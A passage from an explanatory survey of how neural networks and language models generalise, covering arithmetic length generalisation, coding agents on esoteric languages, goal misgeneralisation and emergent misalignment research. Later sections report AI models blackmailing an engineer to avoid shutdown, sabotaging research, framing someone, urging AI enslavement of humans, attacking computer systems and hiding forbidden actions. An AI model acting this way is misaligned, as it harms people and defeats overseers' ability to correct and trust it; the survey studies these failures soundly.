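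Newer models can handle larger numbers. According to *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), most models now solve over 90% of three-digit multiplications without writing any steps, but even frontier models can't solve five-digit ones this way. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), frontier models stayed above 50% up to eight digits, smaller models' scores fell sharply at four, and every model failed at 15.

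A model can show a decline like this even if it has learned the procedure. Multiplying two $d$-digit numbers by hand takes $d^2$ one-digit products, plus additions. If a model gets each product right 99% of the time, independently, it gets all of them right 91% of the time for three digits, 53% for eight and 10% for 15. Real errors may not be independent, but small error rates can compound into what looks like a sharp limit.

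### Problems of unfamiliar length

Length generalisation means solving problems longer than any in training. Addition is a common test because one procedure works for numbers of any length. A person lines up the digits, adds each column from the right, and carries a 1 when a column reaches 10. A language model normally writes its answer from the left, so it has to work out the carries before it writes the first digit. In 381 + 619 = 1000, the first digit depends on a carry that starts in the last column.

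The model also has to find the right digits to add. Language models are transformers, networks in which each position in a text can use information from earlier positions. They usually receive position encodings, numbers that indicate each token's place in the text.

In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on addition. The models did no better than chance on problems five or more tokens longer than those in training. The researchers had placed the training problems at random points in a longer window, so training used all the position encodings. Untrained encodings therefore could not fully explain the failure.

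The same kind of transformer easily handled longer inputs on other tasks. After training on counting sequences of up to 60 numbers, it was nearly perfect on sequences of 150. To explain the difference, Zhou and colleagues defined RASP-L, a small programming language whose operations a transformer can carry out in the same way at any length. For example, a RASP-L program can look for a matching token or move to the next position, but it cannot calculate the middle position of a sequence.

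| Task | Is there a short RASP-L program? | Did it extend to longer inputs? |
|---|---|---|
| Copy letters that are all different | Yes: find the current letter in the original and write the one after it | Yes |
| Sort numbers | Yes | Yes |
| Copy letters that repeat | No: matching letters does not identify the position | No |
| Say whether a string has an even number of 1s (parity) | No: it needs a running answer or an ever larger sum | No |
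| Add numbers in the usual format | No: it needs arithmetic on positions | No |

Zhou and colleagues conjecture that a transformer will probably generalise to longer inputs on a task if a short RASP-L program solves the task at every length and no shorter program fits the training data but fails elsewhere. The second condition excludes competing programs like the XOR rule in the red-pixel example. They also describe a task where RASP-L predicts the model's behaviour correctly, while the preference for low-degree functions that Abbe and colleagues proposed does not.

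RASP-L was not fully formal, so it was hard to prove that a task had no short program. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) turned the idea into a theorem about an idealised learner. The learner picks a transformer that is correct on all inputs up to length $n/2$ and is nearly the simplest such transformer by a particular measure. For a precisely defined class of tasks, this transformer is also correct on inputs up to length $n$ once $n$ is large enough.

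The theorem does not specify how large $n$ must be, and ordinary training does not explicitly minimise the measure. Like Ge and colleagues' theorem, this one depends on a preference for simplicity. However, its predictions agreed with experiments on a range of tasks, so it is one of the few theories that can be used to predict where a network will fail.

Models can also fail on problems that are shorter than those in their training data. *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities* (Bhatia, 2026) describes a small transformer trained on a million solutions to the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles into order. The model solved 99.9% of new random puzzles but failed on one that was a single move from the solution. Given a puzzle that was already solved, it made several moves and then tried an illegal one. Only about one random arrangement in three million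 can be solved in 20 moves or fewer, so the training data contained almost no easy puzzles.

### What position encodings and written steps repair

Zhou and colleagues improved models' addition by changing the format of the problems so that a shorter program would work. They wrote the answer starting with its last digit, which let the model carry as a person does. They also put matching letters before the digits in each column, so 54 + 37 became "a5b4 + a3b7". With both changes, most models trained on numbers of more than 40 digits added 50-digit numbers perfectly, even when a carry ran through every column. When the answer was in the usual order, handling long carries required more examples of them in the training data as well as the letters.

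McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*, built each digit's column into its position encoding. They wrote numbers backwards and counted positions from the start of each number, so digits in the same column received the same encoding. They trained models on numbers of up to 20 digits for a day on a single graphics processor, and the best model reached 99% accuracy when adding numbers of up to 100 digits.

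The repair works partly by making long numbers less unfamiliar. During training, the count started at a random value between 1 and 100, so the model practised with encodings it would need for longer numbers. McLeish and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot go beyond the encodings used in training. They also report that an earlier method depended heavily on the random seed, with some models nearly perfect at 100 digits and others at 0% accuracy by 90. D'Amour and colleagues found the same kind of underspecification in image classifiers.

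Writing out steps can also help, if each step is simple. To solve parity, Zhou and colleagues had the model write "even" or "odd" again after each 1, and most models trained on strings longer than 35 were perfect on strings of length 50. But adding steps to the easy task of finding the most common symbol made the models do worse at it. *Universal Length Generalization with Turing Programs* (2024) used steps that each copy the previous one with small changes. Its models could add numbers well beyond the 50 digits used in training, even when the two numbers had different lengths.

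Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, explain why the format matters. In principle, a transformer that writes out its steps can carry out any computation. But they prove that a transformer with a fixed set of symbols and standard position encodings is guaranteed to generalise to longer inputs only on a much smaller class of problems, roughly those that can be solved in a fixed number of parallel steps.

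One obstacle is finding the latest value of a variable that has changed many times. Kraus and colleagues give each memory location its own label and record every change as a move from the old value to the new one. If a variable starts at 0 and has gone from 0 to 1 three times and from 1 to 0 twice, it must now be 1. The model can work this out by counting the changes, without finding the most recent one. With an unlimited supply of labels, the idealised learner can extend any computation. Similar formats also improved the answers of three pretrained models, the largest with 70 billion weights.

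Most of these repairs are difficult to add to an existing model. In the survey *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, Ni (2026) finds that special number formats and position encodings often cannot be applied after pretraining. Fine-tuning on varied numerical examples and giving the model help during use, such as a calculator, have worked more consistently.

Large commercial models still made mistakes when adding long numbers in 2025. Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, asked Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and other models to add numbers of up to 100 digits and write only the answer. Accuracy fell as the numbers got longer. For the three named models, 63% to 92% of the errors came from either shifting one number by a few digits or carrying incorrectly where a column added up to 9 or 10.

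GPT-5 did better at addition when the number of digits was a multiple of three, because it processes digits in groups of three. Carrying mistakes seemed to occur independently. About 19% of columns in a random addition add up to 9 or 10, so a model that gets 2% of these columns wrong would get about 93% of 20-digit sums right and 68% of 100-digit sums. Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better when it could run code, though it sometimes failed to use the tool or copied the result incorrectly.

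### A number missing from training

A model may also face a symbol used in an unfamiliar way. In *Nothing from Something*, Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026) trained models the size of GPT-2 on 10,000 sums such as 4 − 6 − 1 − 4 = −7. None of the sums had zero as an input or as the whole answer, and the symbol "0" appeared only at the end of answers like 10. The researchers pretrained one model on unfiltered text and another on web text from which they had removed digits and mathematical symbols, except in common dates and times.

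None of the models generalised to problems involving zero, and neither did two open models with a billion weights. But with 64 such problems in the training set, the model pretrained on filtered text solved over 60% of new ones, and with 1,024 it solved over 90%. On average, it needed 48.5% fewer examples than a model without pretraining to reach the same accuracy, so pretraining on ordinary language had helped it learn arithmetic.

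It is less clear that the models lacked a concept of zero. Many rules for "0" would fit the training sums, and the models had no information that adding 0 leaves a number unchanged. Unfamiliarity alone does not explain the result, because models did better when the researchers withheld a middle digit. They did badly when the withheld digit was 0 or 9, and in base 8 they did worst with 0 and 7. Zeng and colleagues suggest that models can interpolate between neighbouring digits but struggle at the ends of the range. All of these models were small and answered without writing any steps.

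### Unfamiliar programming languages

*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested leading models on five programming languages that people invented as jokes or puzzles. For example, Brainfuck has only eight commands, Whitespace uses only spaces, tabs and line breaks, and Shakespeare programs look like plays. GitHub projects labelled Python outnumber those labelled with each of these languages by a factor of between 340 and more than 60,000. The benchmark sets the same 80 problems in each language and includes the language's documentation in the prompt.

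On *EsoLang-Bench*, the best models solved all 80 problems in Python but at most 11.2% in any of the unusual languages, where they solved none outside the easiest quarter. Adding three solved examples to the prompt raised accuracy by only 0.8 points on average. The *EsoLang-Bench* conference abstract concluded that in-context learning mainly activates what a model already knows. Agents, which can run programs and edit files, did not do much better at first. The EsoLang-Bench website reported that OpenAI's Codex solved 13.8% of the Brainfuck problems.

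A follow-up study in June 2026 changed the picture. Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, gave six agents a lasting workspace, unlimited runs of their programs and three chances to submit each answer. They left out the fifth language, Unlambda, because it ran too slowly. GPT-5.4, set to its highest reasoning effort, took part in both studies:

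| Language | GPT-5.4, best result with prompts and limited feedback | GPT-5.4 as an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 6.2% | 98.8% |
| Befunge-98 | 11.2% | 100% |
| Whitespace | 0% | 100% |
| Shakespeare | 2.5% | 100% |

Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 86.9% as an agent, so the low scores in the first study reflected the test conditions rather than a limit on what the models could do. Both models are also older than the leading ones of December 2026.

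The agents often wrote Python programs to generate the Brainfuck code instead of writing the unfamiliar language themselves. They then tested and corrected those programs. When the researchers banned this method, GPT-5.4 solved only 29 of the 80 Brainfuck problems and Opus 4.6 solved 27. Using Python turned much of an unfamiliar task into a familiar one, which is a useful kind of generalisation but differs from becoming fluent in the new language.

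A written description of the strategy did not help weaker agents. A library of Python helper code increased the number of Brainfuck problems Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved from 12 to 64, but the smaller Haiku 4.5 improved only from 4 to 7. Haiku also gained little from more chances to run its programs, which suggests that feedback helps only models that are already good enough to use it.

Wang and colleagues argue that models need tools for some inputs because no practical change to the weights would let them handle those inputs. Their example of facts newer than the training data is convincing. Their other main example, exact arithmetic on long numbers, is less convincing because McLeish and colleagues trained a small transformer to add 100-digit numbers almost perfectly.

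### Reasoning and reinforcement learning under shift

Many current models write a reasoning trace, a series of intermediate steps, before they answer. In 2025, Chengshuai Zhao and colleagues tested whether this still works on unfamiliar problems by training small transformers from scratch to transform strings of letters step by step. The models were nearly perfect on familiar transformations but mostly failed on new ones, and they also did worse when the length or format changed. A little fine-tuning on the new cases restored their accuracy. Zhao and colleagues called such reasoning a "mirage", but their models had very narrow training, so the result may not apply to models trained on much of the web.

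In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Apple researchers tested large models on puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, where $n$ discs require $2^n - 1$ moves. Accuracy collapsed beyond a certain puzzle size. Critics replied that writing out every move could exceed the models' output limits, and that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution. They also found that models could write a program to solve a large Tower of Hanoi puzzle, so the result depended, as with Brainfuck, on whether the model had to write out the full answer itself.

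The fine-tuning method also matters. In January 2025, Chu and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates worked answers. One task was to make 24 from four playing cards. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. Supervised fine-tuning lowered accuracy under the new rule from 11.5% to 3.4%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 15.0%. In a navigation task where the test gave directions in a new way, supervised fine-tuning lowered accuracy from 80.8% to 1.3%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 91.8%.

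Lin and colleagues argued later in 2025 that much of this difference came from using the same instruction throughout supervised training. With varied instructions and worked reasoning to imitate, supervised fine-tuning did about as well as reinforcement learning on the card game and a box-pushing puzzle, so the variety of the training data may matter as much as the method. Gains from reinforcement learning do not reliably carry over to new subjects either. Zhu and colleagues could guarantee a gain for only some pairs of subjects.

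### Proofs of open problems

Language models can do more than repeat known answers. In May 2026, an OpenAI model solved a previously unsolved problem by disproving Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians checked the proof (The Decoder, *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...*, May 2026).

In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, it is NP-hard, and so probably impractical, to find approximate answers even slightly better than those the standard methods give. In *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), Scott Aaronson reports that the proof has a version for Lean, a program that checks every logical step. He also quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the problem for years,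 as saying that the proof uses a completely new construction.

These results also limit what we can conclude from failures on small tasks. Zeng and colleagues point out that models which won mathematics competitions had trained on problems similar in kind and difficulty, so their success did not show that they could go beyond what they had learned. That objection is weaker for a problem that experts had failed to solve for decades. But an unsolved problem is not necessarily out-of-distribution in every respect, because the models had trained on a great deal of mathematics and a new proof can combine many familiar steps. The proofs are strong evidence of generalisation to new combinations, and weaker evidence about unfamiliar kinds of task.

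Mathematics also has an unusual advantage, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of producing a correct proof on each independent attempt. The chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is $1 - 0.999^k$, which is over 99% for 5,000 attempts. A reliable checker can then pick out a correct proof from the 5,000 candidates, which would be hard to do without one. A published proof therefore shows that a system can succeed, but not how often. A checker can also provide the reward in reinforcement learning, even for problems that no person has solved.

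An answer that is easy to check can still be hard to find. A counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in algebra, which the AI model Fable helped to find, takes very little time to verify. Yet Terence Tao judged in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it. The model had to make promising attempts before checking could help. Similarly, the stronger coding agents gained more from running their programs than Haiku did.

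### Work that no program can check

The research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) reports that none of the models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% against this standard and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 82%, although the two scored nearly the same on Epoch's index of benchmarks. Two Claude models did reach the level of a contractor when analysing a data centre.

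In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stay with their first attempt, and they had trouble identifying the most important findings. They also rated their own work above better work by people. Without an outside checker, a model that misjudges quality cannot reliably choose the best of many attempts.

Unlike mathematical proofs, Epoch's tasks have no checker. They also require judgement about what a reader needs, and Epoch's own staff set the standard, so other employers might grade the same work differently. The results do not show which of these differences matters most. Researchers could isolate the effect of a checker by giving models the same open-ended task with and without reliable feedback on their drafts.

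## How trained behaviour carries over to new situations

A model can keep its skills in an unfamiliar situation but use them for something its developers did not intend. Game-playing agents have done this after small changes to the game, and language models fine-tuned on one narrow task have given harmful answers to unrelated questions. Good behaviour can also extend well beyond the training examples. Developers have found some kinds of training that achieve this, but mostly by trial and error.

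### When skills carry over and goals do not

CoinRun is a video game for testing reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by rewarding it for certain results. As *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) explains, the character starts at the far left of each level and the coin lies at the far right. Hitting an obstacle ends the level, and the only reward is for collecting the coin. In training, an agent that looks for the coin therefore earns the same reward as one that just runs to the right end.

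In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on these levels and then moved the coin to random places. The agent generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

The score alone can hide an agent's failure to pursue the intended goal. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels of the game of the same name collected the moved coin 59% of the time. This looks like partial success, but the agent did not seek out the coin and kept moving right past it. A baseline agent, used to estimate how often an agent picks up the coin in passing, collected it 55.5% of the time. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava.

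Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, give a definition that covers any learning system. It starts from underspecification, the fact that models which do equally well in training can behave differently on other data. To separate failures of goal from failures of skill, Shah and colleagues add two definitions:

- A model is capable of a task in some setting if a little tuning would make it do the task well there, compared with learning the task from scratch.
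- A model's behaviour is consistent with a goal in some setting if it already performs that task well there, with no further tuning.

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a model is capable of the intended task in the test setting, but its behaviour there fits some other goal instead of the intended one. The CoinRun agent is an example if a little extra training would teach it to fetch the coin, which seems likely. An agent that got stuck at the first obstacle would not be an example, because its behaviour would not achieve any other goal either. The definition does not require the agent to want something or to represent a goal internally. Goal misgeneralisation also differs from cases where developers reward the wrong thing, since the reward in CoinRun was correct.

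Langosco and colleagues found that the failure became rarer as more training levels had a randomly placed coin. A rough calculation shows why a few such levels might not be enough. Suppose an agent that runs to the end picks up a randomly placed coin 59% of the time, and an agent that looks for the coin always gets it. If 1% of training levels have a randomly placed coin, the agent that runs to the end earns only 0.4 percentage points less reward. If half of them do, it earns about 20 points less, and training favours the intended behaviour much more strongly.

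An agent can also create the unfamiliar situation itself. In a game from Shah and colleagues, agents collected apples for reward and picked up shields for protection from monsters. Some agents trained in 25-step games, in which monsters were almost always present. In longer games, these agents kept collecting shields after they had destroyed the monsters, while agents trained in 100-step games did not.

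Language models can fail in a similar way without any reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, ten example dialogues in which the values of two unknowns had to be requested before evaluating an expression. Gopher handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly, but when given 6 + 2, which has none, it replied "What's 6?"

Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to produce the failure, so the examples are weak evidence of how common it is. One exception is an agent that other researchers had trained to visit coloured spheres in the right order, often alongside a bot that already did so. The agent learned to follow the bot. When the bot visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent still followed it and did far worse than an agent moving at random, even though its inputs included the penalties it was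 receiving.

### Broad misbehaviour from narrow fine-tuning

In CoinRun, training never distinguished the intended goal from an alternative goal. More surprisingly, fine-tuning on a narrow task can change behaviour that has no obvious connection to the task. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) call this emergent misalignment in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They first reported it in February 2025, and *Nature* published the paper in January 2026.

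Researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests that did not mention security. Each answer was code with a security flaw, without any comment. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new requests. But it also gave misaligned answers 20% of the time to eight questions unrelated to code, while the original GPT-4o never did. Some answers asserted that AIs should enslave humans, and others praised Nazi ideology or gave illegal advice. A second copy of GPT-4o judged how harmful each answer was, and the researchers discarded incoherent answers.

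Three control experiments narrowed down the cause. Fine-tuning on secure code did not have a similar effect, so training on code was not enough. Fine-tuning on the same insecure code did not have a similar effect either when the user had asked for insecure code, for example for teaching. Models fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests did comply with them but did not show the same broad misalignment, whereas the insecure-code models typically still refused such requests. Betley and colleagues therefore suggest that the intent implied by the training examples matters, not just their content.

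The rate varied a lot between models. It was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1, and lower for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini than for GPT-4o. But weaker models can show the effect too. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, a 2025 paper by Turner, Soligo and colleagues, reports it in three families of models, including one model with only half a billion weights. Training on data such as bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous suggestions for extreme sports produced misaligned answers up to 40% of the time. The answers were 99% coherent, compared with 67% in earlier work.

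Misalignment also depended on the format of the question. When Betley and colleagues asked for answers in the form of Python code, the insecure-code models gave more misaligned answers, including some models that had seemed unaffected. In another experiment, they instructed a language model to be evil and had it continue sequences of numbers, then fine-tuned GPT-4o on the sequences without the instruction. Numbers such as 666 and 911 were common in these data. The fine-tuned model's misalignment was strongest when the test questions had the same structure as the training examples.

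Researchers soon found other kinds of narrow training that cause broad misalignment. Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues, in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs*, produced it by training models to stop refusing requests in a single area, such as cybersecurity. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, list some odder examples from 2025, including training on aesthetic preferences, scatological answers, and facts that were harmless individually but together implied a particular persona.

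### How solid the effect is

Most of these studies use a handful of questions and one language model as the judge, so the exact rates are not very reliable. Domingues and colleagues built a larger test with 3,202 prompts covering eight kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception, discrimination and flattery. They left out prompts on the same subject as the fine-tuning data because, for example, a model trained to give bad medical advice is expected to give it. They then fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets.

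For 12 of the datasets, Domingues and colleagues also trained control models on the same prompts with good answers, and these showed almost no increase in misbehaviour. This is good evidence that the effect comes from the content of the answers. However, models with nearly the same overall rate of misbehaviour could misbehave in very different ways, so the rate alone is a poor guide to what a model will do. Some of these differences may be due to the random seed, because each combination was trained only once.

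Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, are more sceptical. They fine-tuned a model with 14 billion weights on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. At first, about 40 safe examples seemed to undo the misalignment, and the model then seemed to resist becoming misaligned again. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared and the second round of risky advice did misalign the model.

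Rao and colleagues reproduced the original effect, so their results mainly count against claims about how easily it can be reversed. They studied only one model in detail, but their experiment shows that a feature as superficial as length can affect how far a change in behaviour extends.

### Rival explanations

One explanation is that fine-tuning selects a persona that the model learned in pretraining. Pretraining text comes from malicious writers as well as helpful ones, so a model learns to imitate both. Insecure code without a warning is more typical of a malicious assistant than of a helpful one, so training on it could strengthen the malicious persona in every context.

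A simple version of this account uses the same reasoning as for in-context learning. Suppose the odds of a malicious persona, compared with a well-meaning one, start at 1 to 10,000, and the malicious persona is three times as likely to produce unrequested insecure code. Each training example then multiplies the odds by 3, so after nine examples they are about 2 to 1 in favour of the malicious persona. If the user has asked for insecure code, both personas would provide it, so the odds stay the same. This would explain why that control experiment did not produce misalignment.

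Taken literally, however, the calculation implies that the malicious persona would be practically certain after 6,000 examples, but GPT-4o gave misaligned answers only 20% of the time. Either training is quite unlike this kind of inference, or much of the probability goes to other personas, such as a careless programmer who means no harm.

Wang and others (2025), cited by Betley and colleagues, found that fine-tuning on tasks like writing insecure code strengthens an internal feature they call a "toxic persona", which then becomes active on questions unrelated to code. Other researchers have raised or lowered the rate of misalignment by adding or subtracting similar patterns in a model's internal signals. A base model, which has had only pretraining, also became misaligned after fine-tuning on insecure code, so the effect does not depend on the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

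These findings help explain which internal features produce the behaviour, but not why training strengthens them when the network could learn an exception for code. A second explanation is that this happens because the general solution is easier to learn than the narrow one. "Give harmful answers" is a simpler rule than "give harmful answers if the question is about code, and otherwise behave normally". Both fit the fine-tuning data, which contain only questions about code, so a bias towards simplicity would favour the broad rule, although the same bias led networks to the intended rule in some earlier experiments.

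Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried to find narrow solutions by changing the learning schedule for one fine-tuning task. None of their successful runs made the model behave better elsewhere without fitting the training data less well. The second explanation predicts this, but a failed search on one task is weak evidence that no narrow solution exists. Turner and colleagues' results also fit this explanation, because they caused broad misalignment with a rank-1 adapter, one of the smallest kinds of change to a model's weights.

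The effect of format is harder to explain this way. A fully general rule would apply equally to every question, but models misbehave more when a question looks like their training data. They seem to learn something broad but still partly tied to the original context.

Both explanations could be right. A malicious persona that already exists after pretraining might be what makes the general solution easy to learn. Domingues and colleagues consider the question open because the evidence for each explanation comes from different models, datasets and training methods, so nobody has tested the explanations against one another.

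### Teaching reasons instead of cases

If narrow training can make a model broadly worse, a well-chosen dataset might make it broadly better. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried this at Anthropic after its Claude 4 models misbehaved in tests that used fictional scenarios. In one, a model acting as an agent with access to a company's emails could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Most of the models' safety training had consisted of ordinary chat without tools. Kutasov and colleagues think that when the safety training did not cover a situation, the models fell back on what they had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave in stories.

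The obvious remedy was to train on similar scenarios. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved after training on each of several datasets, averaged over three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime).

| Extra training data | Amount | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | — | 22% |
| Scenarios like the tests, in which the model does not take the unethical option | About 30 million tokens | 15% |
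| Similar scenarios, with more ethical reasoning in the answers | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More of the same | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

The advice data differed from the tests in that the user, not the model, faced the dilemma, and the model only had to talk about it rather than act. Yet this dataset did as well as one 28 times its size that closely resembled the tests. It also gave the best overall result on a separate automated audit of misbehaviour. Training on scenarios like the tests reduced misbehaviour on the tests but not on such audits, which made the remaining problems harder to detect.

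Reasons may help because examples of good conduct are ambiguous. A thousand transcripts in which a model does not blackmail anyone are consistent with both a general concern for people and a narrow rule against blackmail in office emails. An explanation of why blackmail is wrong excludes many such narrow rules.

But the experiments don't fully isolate the effect of reasons. In the last step of making the advice data, Claude rewrote each answer to match Anthropic's constitution, a document that sets out how Claude should behave and why. Without that step, the misalignment rate was 19%, barely better than with no extra training. This result shows that training on a different kind of situation was not enough to lower the rate much. But rewriting could have improved the answers in several ways, so the quality of the advice may matter as much as the presence of reasons.

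Before the model learned to act as an assistant, Kutasov and colleagues also trained it on documents about the constitution and on stories in which AIs behave admirably. Few or none of these resembled the tests. In one experiment, this training lowered the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. Such improvements lasted through later reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. In a related project, Anthropic reported in 2026 that teaching a model the content of its specification improves how it generalises from later alignment training.

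These results give some support to the persona explanation. If models fall back on characters from their pretraining text, adding better characters should help, and it did. Claude Sonnet 4 also misbehaved much more in one test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as though part of its safety training applied only to that name.

### Whether alignment training generalises well

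Seven months later, another part of Anthropic gave a less encouraging assessment. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also mentions incidents in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to hide actions they were not allowed to take.

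The two accounts are mostly compatible. Kutasov and colleagues found that the most direct method had narrow effects, and they reached their best datasets by trying many variants. A typical attempt could therefore generalise poorly even if the best ones generalise well. They also report that a narrow effect persisted in a later model, Claude Opus 4.5, which answered differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked what it believes itself.

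It is less clear how much the successful methods achieve. Kutasov and colleagues tested three scenarios and a finite set of audits, mostly on small and medium-sized models, and they say they do not fully understand why the methods work. Anthropic has applied the methods to every Claude model since Opus 4.5, which misbehaved in none of the original tests. If training on principles carried over to all situations, serious incidents should have become very rare, but Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that it carries over so widely.

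OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, writes in the essay *An Alien Mind* (2026) that "the fundamental challenge of AI alignment is generalization." As models become more capable, people use them in situations less and less like those in training, and the values the models learned may not carry over. Pachocki says that no satisfactory theory of generalisation exists, and doubts that researchers will develop one soon without help from more powerful AI.

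Pachocki divides current alignment training into two types and sees a weakness in each. The first rewards models for good conduct during reinforcement learning, which works well on average but depends on which situations the training covers. In an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI's agents respected a rule against manipulating people but took other actions that were out of bounds. No existing theory would have predicted which boundaries would carry over to the new situation.

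The other type relies on what the model learned from pretraining text, as Anthropic's stories do. Pachocki worries that if developers then train a model hard enough to achieve difficult goals, it may learn to reason its way around its good dispositions and so lose them. Kutasov and colleagues found that their improvements lasted through reinforcement learning, but that training rewarded harmless behaviour, so it did not put the dispositions under the pressure Pachocki describes. Kutasov and colleagues also say that their methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

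### Evidence that good behaviour carries over

Published failures can make generalisation look less reliable than it is, because researchers look for failures and rarely write papers about unremarkable behaviour. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to Betley and colleagues' questions, although its developers are very unlikely to have trained it on those exact questions. After fine-tuning on insecure code, it still mostly refused harmful requests. In Domingues and colleagues' experiments, narrow fine-tuning with good answers did almost no damage elsewhere.

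Narrow training can also reduce emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues cite Wang and others, who found that a fairly small number of good examples has a noticeable effect, even if the examples come from a different subject. Rao and colleagues' results on answer length are a reason for caution about how quickly the improvement happens.

Some researchers who worry about alignment still judge current models favourably. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document written for Anthropic staff, calls most current language models "pretty well aligned", despite some issues. This is an informed opinion, not a measurement, and it rests largely on ordinary use. Developers can anticipate ordinary use and train for it, so the opinion is weaker evidence of how models behave in situations nobody anticipated.

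Kutasov and colleagues provide stronger evidence, because they deliberately tested behaviour in situations unlike the training data. Training on chat transcripts about other people's dilemmas changed what a model did when it was acting alone with tools. In another experiment, they added tool descriptions to chat-based safety training, and the model's behaviour in the blackmail and sabotage tests improved faster, even though the tools were of no use for the requests. Good behaviour carried over in these cases, but the researchers describe both results as surprising.

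## Predicting performance and behaviour on unfamiliar inputs

OpenAI's Pachocki writes that no satisfactory theory of generalisation exists, but engineers still have to decide whether to trust a network on new data. They can estimate its accuracy from unlabelled inputs, try to detect inputs it was not trained for, or extrapolate from smaller models and smaller tests. Each approach works well on some distribution shifts and badly on others, and engineers usually have no warning of which to expect.

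### What unlabelled data leave open

The inputs a deployed network receives are usually unlabelled. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that such inputs can determine the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier only if assumptions about the shift also determine how likely each label is for each input. Therefore, no method for estimating accuracy from unlabelled inputs can work for every shift.

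Suppose a cat-and-dog network can distinguish only two kinds of picture, and answers "dog" for one and "cat" for the other. Half the training pictures show dogs. The network answers "dog" for 90% of the dogs and 30% of the cats, so its error is 20%. On a new set of pictures, it answers "dog" 84% of the time. If this is a label shift, 90% of the new pictures must show dogs, and the error is 12%. If it is a covariate shift, 25% of the "dog" answers and 12.5% of the "cat" answers are still wrong, so the error is 23%. The unlabelled pictures fit both explanations equally well.

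Most estimators assume covariate shift, according to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026). If the labelling rule has changed too, they still produce an estimate that looks no different from a correct one.

### Thresholds on confidence

Garg and colleagues' own method uses a network's confidence to estimate its error rate on new data. Suppose a network misclassifies 10% of the pictures held out from its training data. An engineer finds the confidence level that 10% of those pictures fall below, say 0.7. If 25% of the new pictures fall below 0.7, the estimated error rate is 25%. In their tests, these estimates were two to four times as accurate as those from earlier methods.

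The estimate is right only if confident mistakes are exactly as common in the new data as unconfident correct answers. This condition can fail when the network relies on a shortcut that stops working. The network may remain confident while its answers become wrong, so the estimated error stays low.

### Agreement between models

Another approach is to compare two models, since at least one of them must be wrong wherever they disagree. But agreement does not show that both are right. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for how often two models are wrong together. If their error rates are $p_1$ and $p_2$ and their errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the rate of shared errors is

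$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

Suppose two networks each misclassify 20 of 100 pictures, and there are only two classes:

| Correlation between errors | Pictures both get wrong | Pictures on which they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 32 |
| 0.5 | 12 | 16 |
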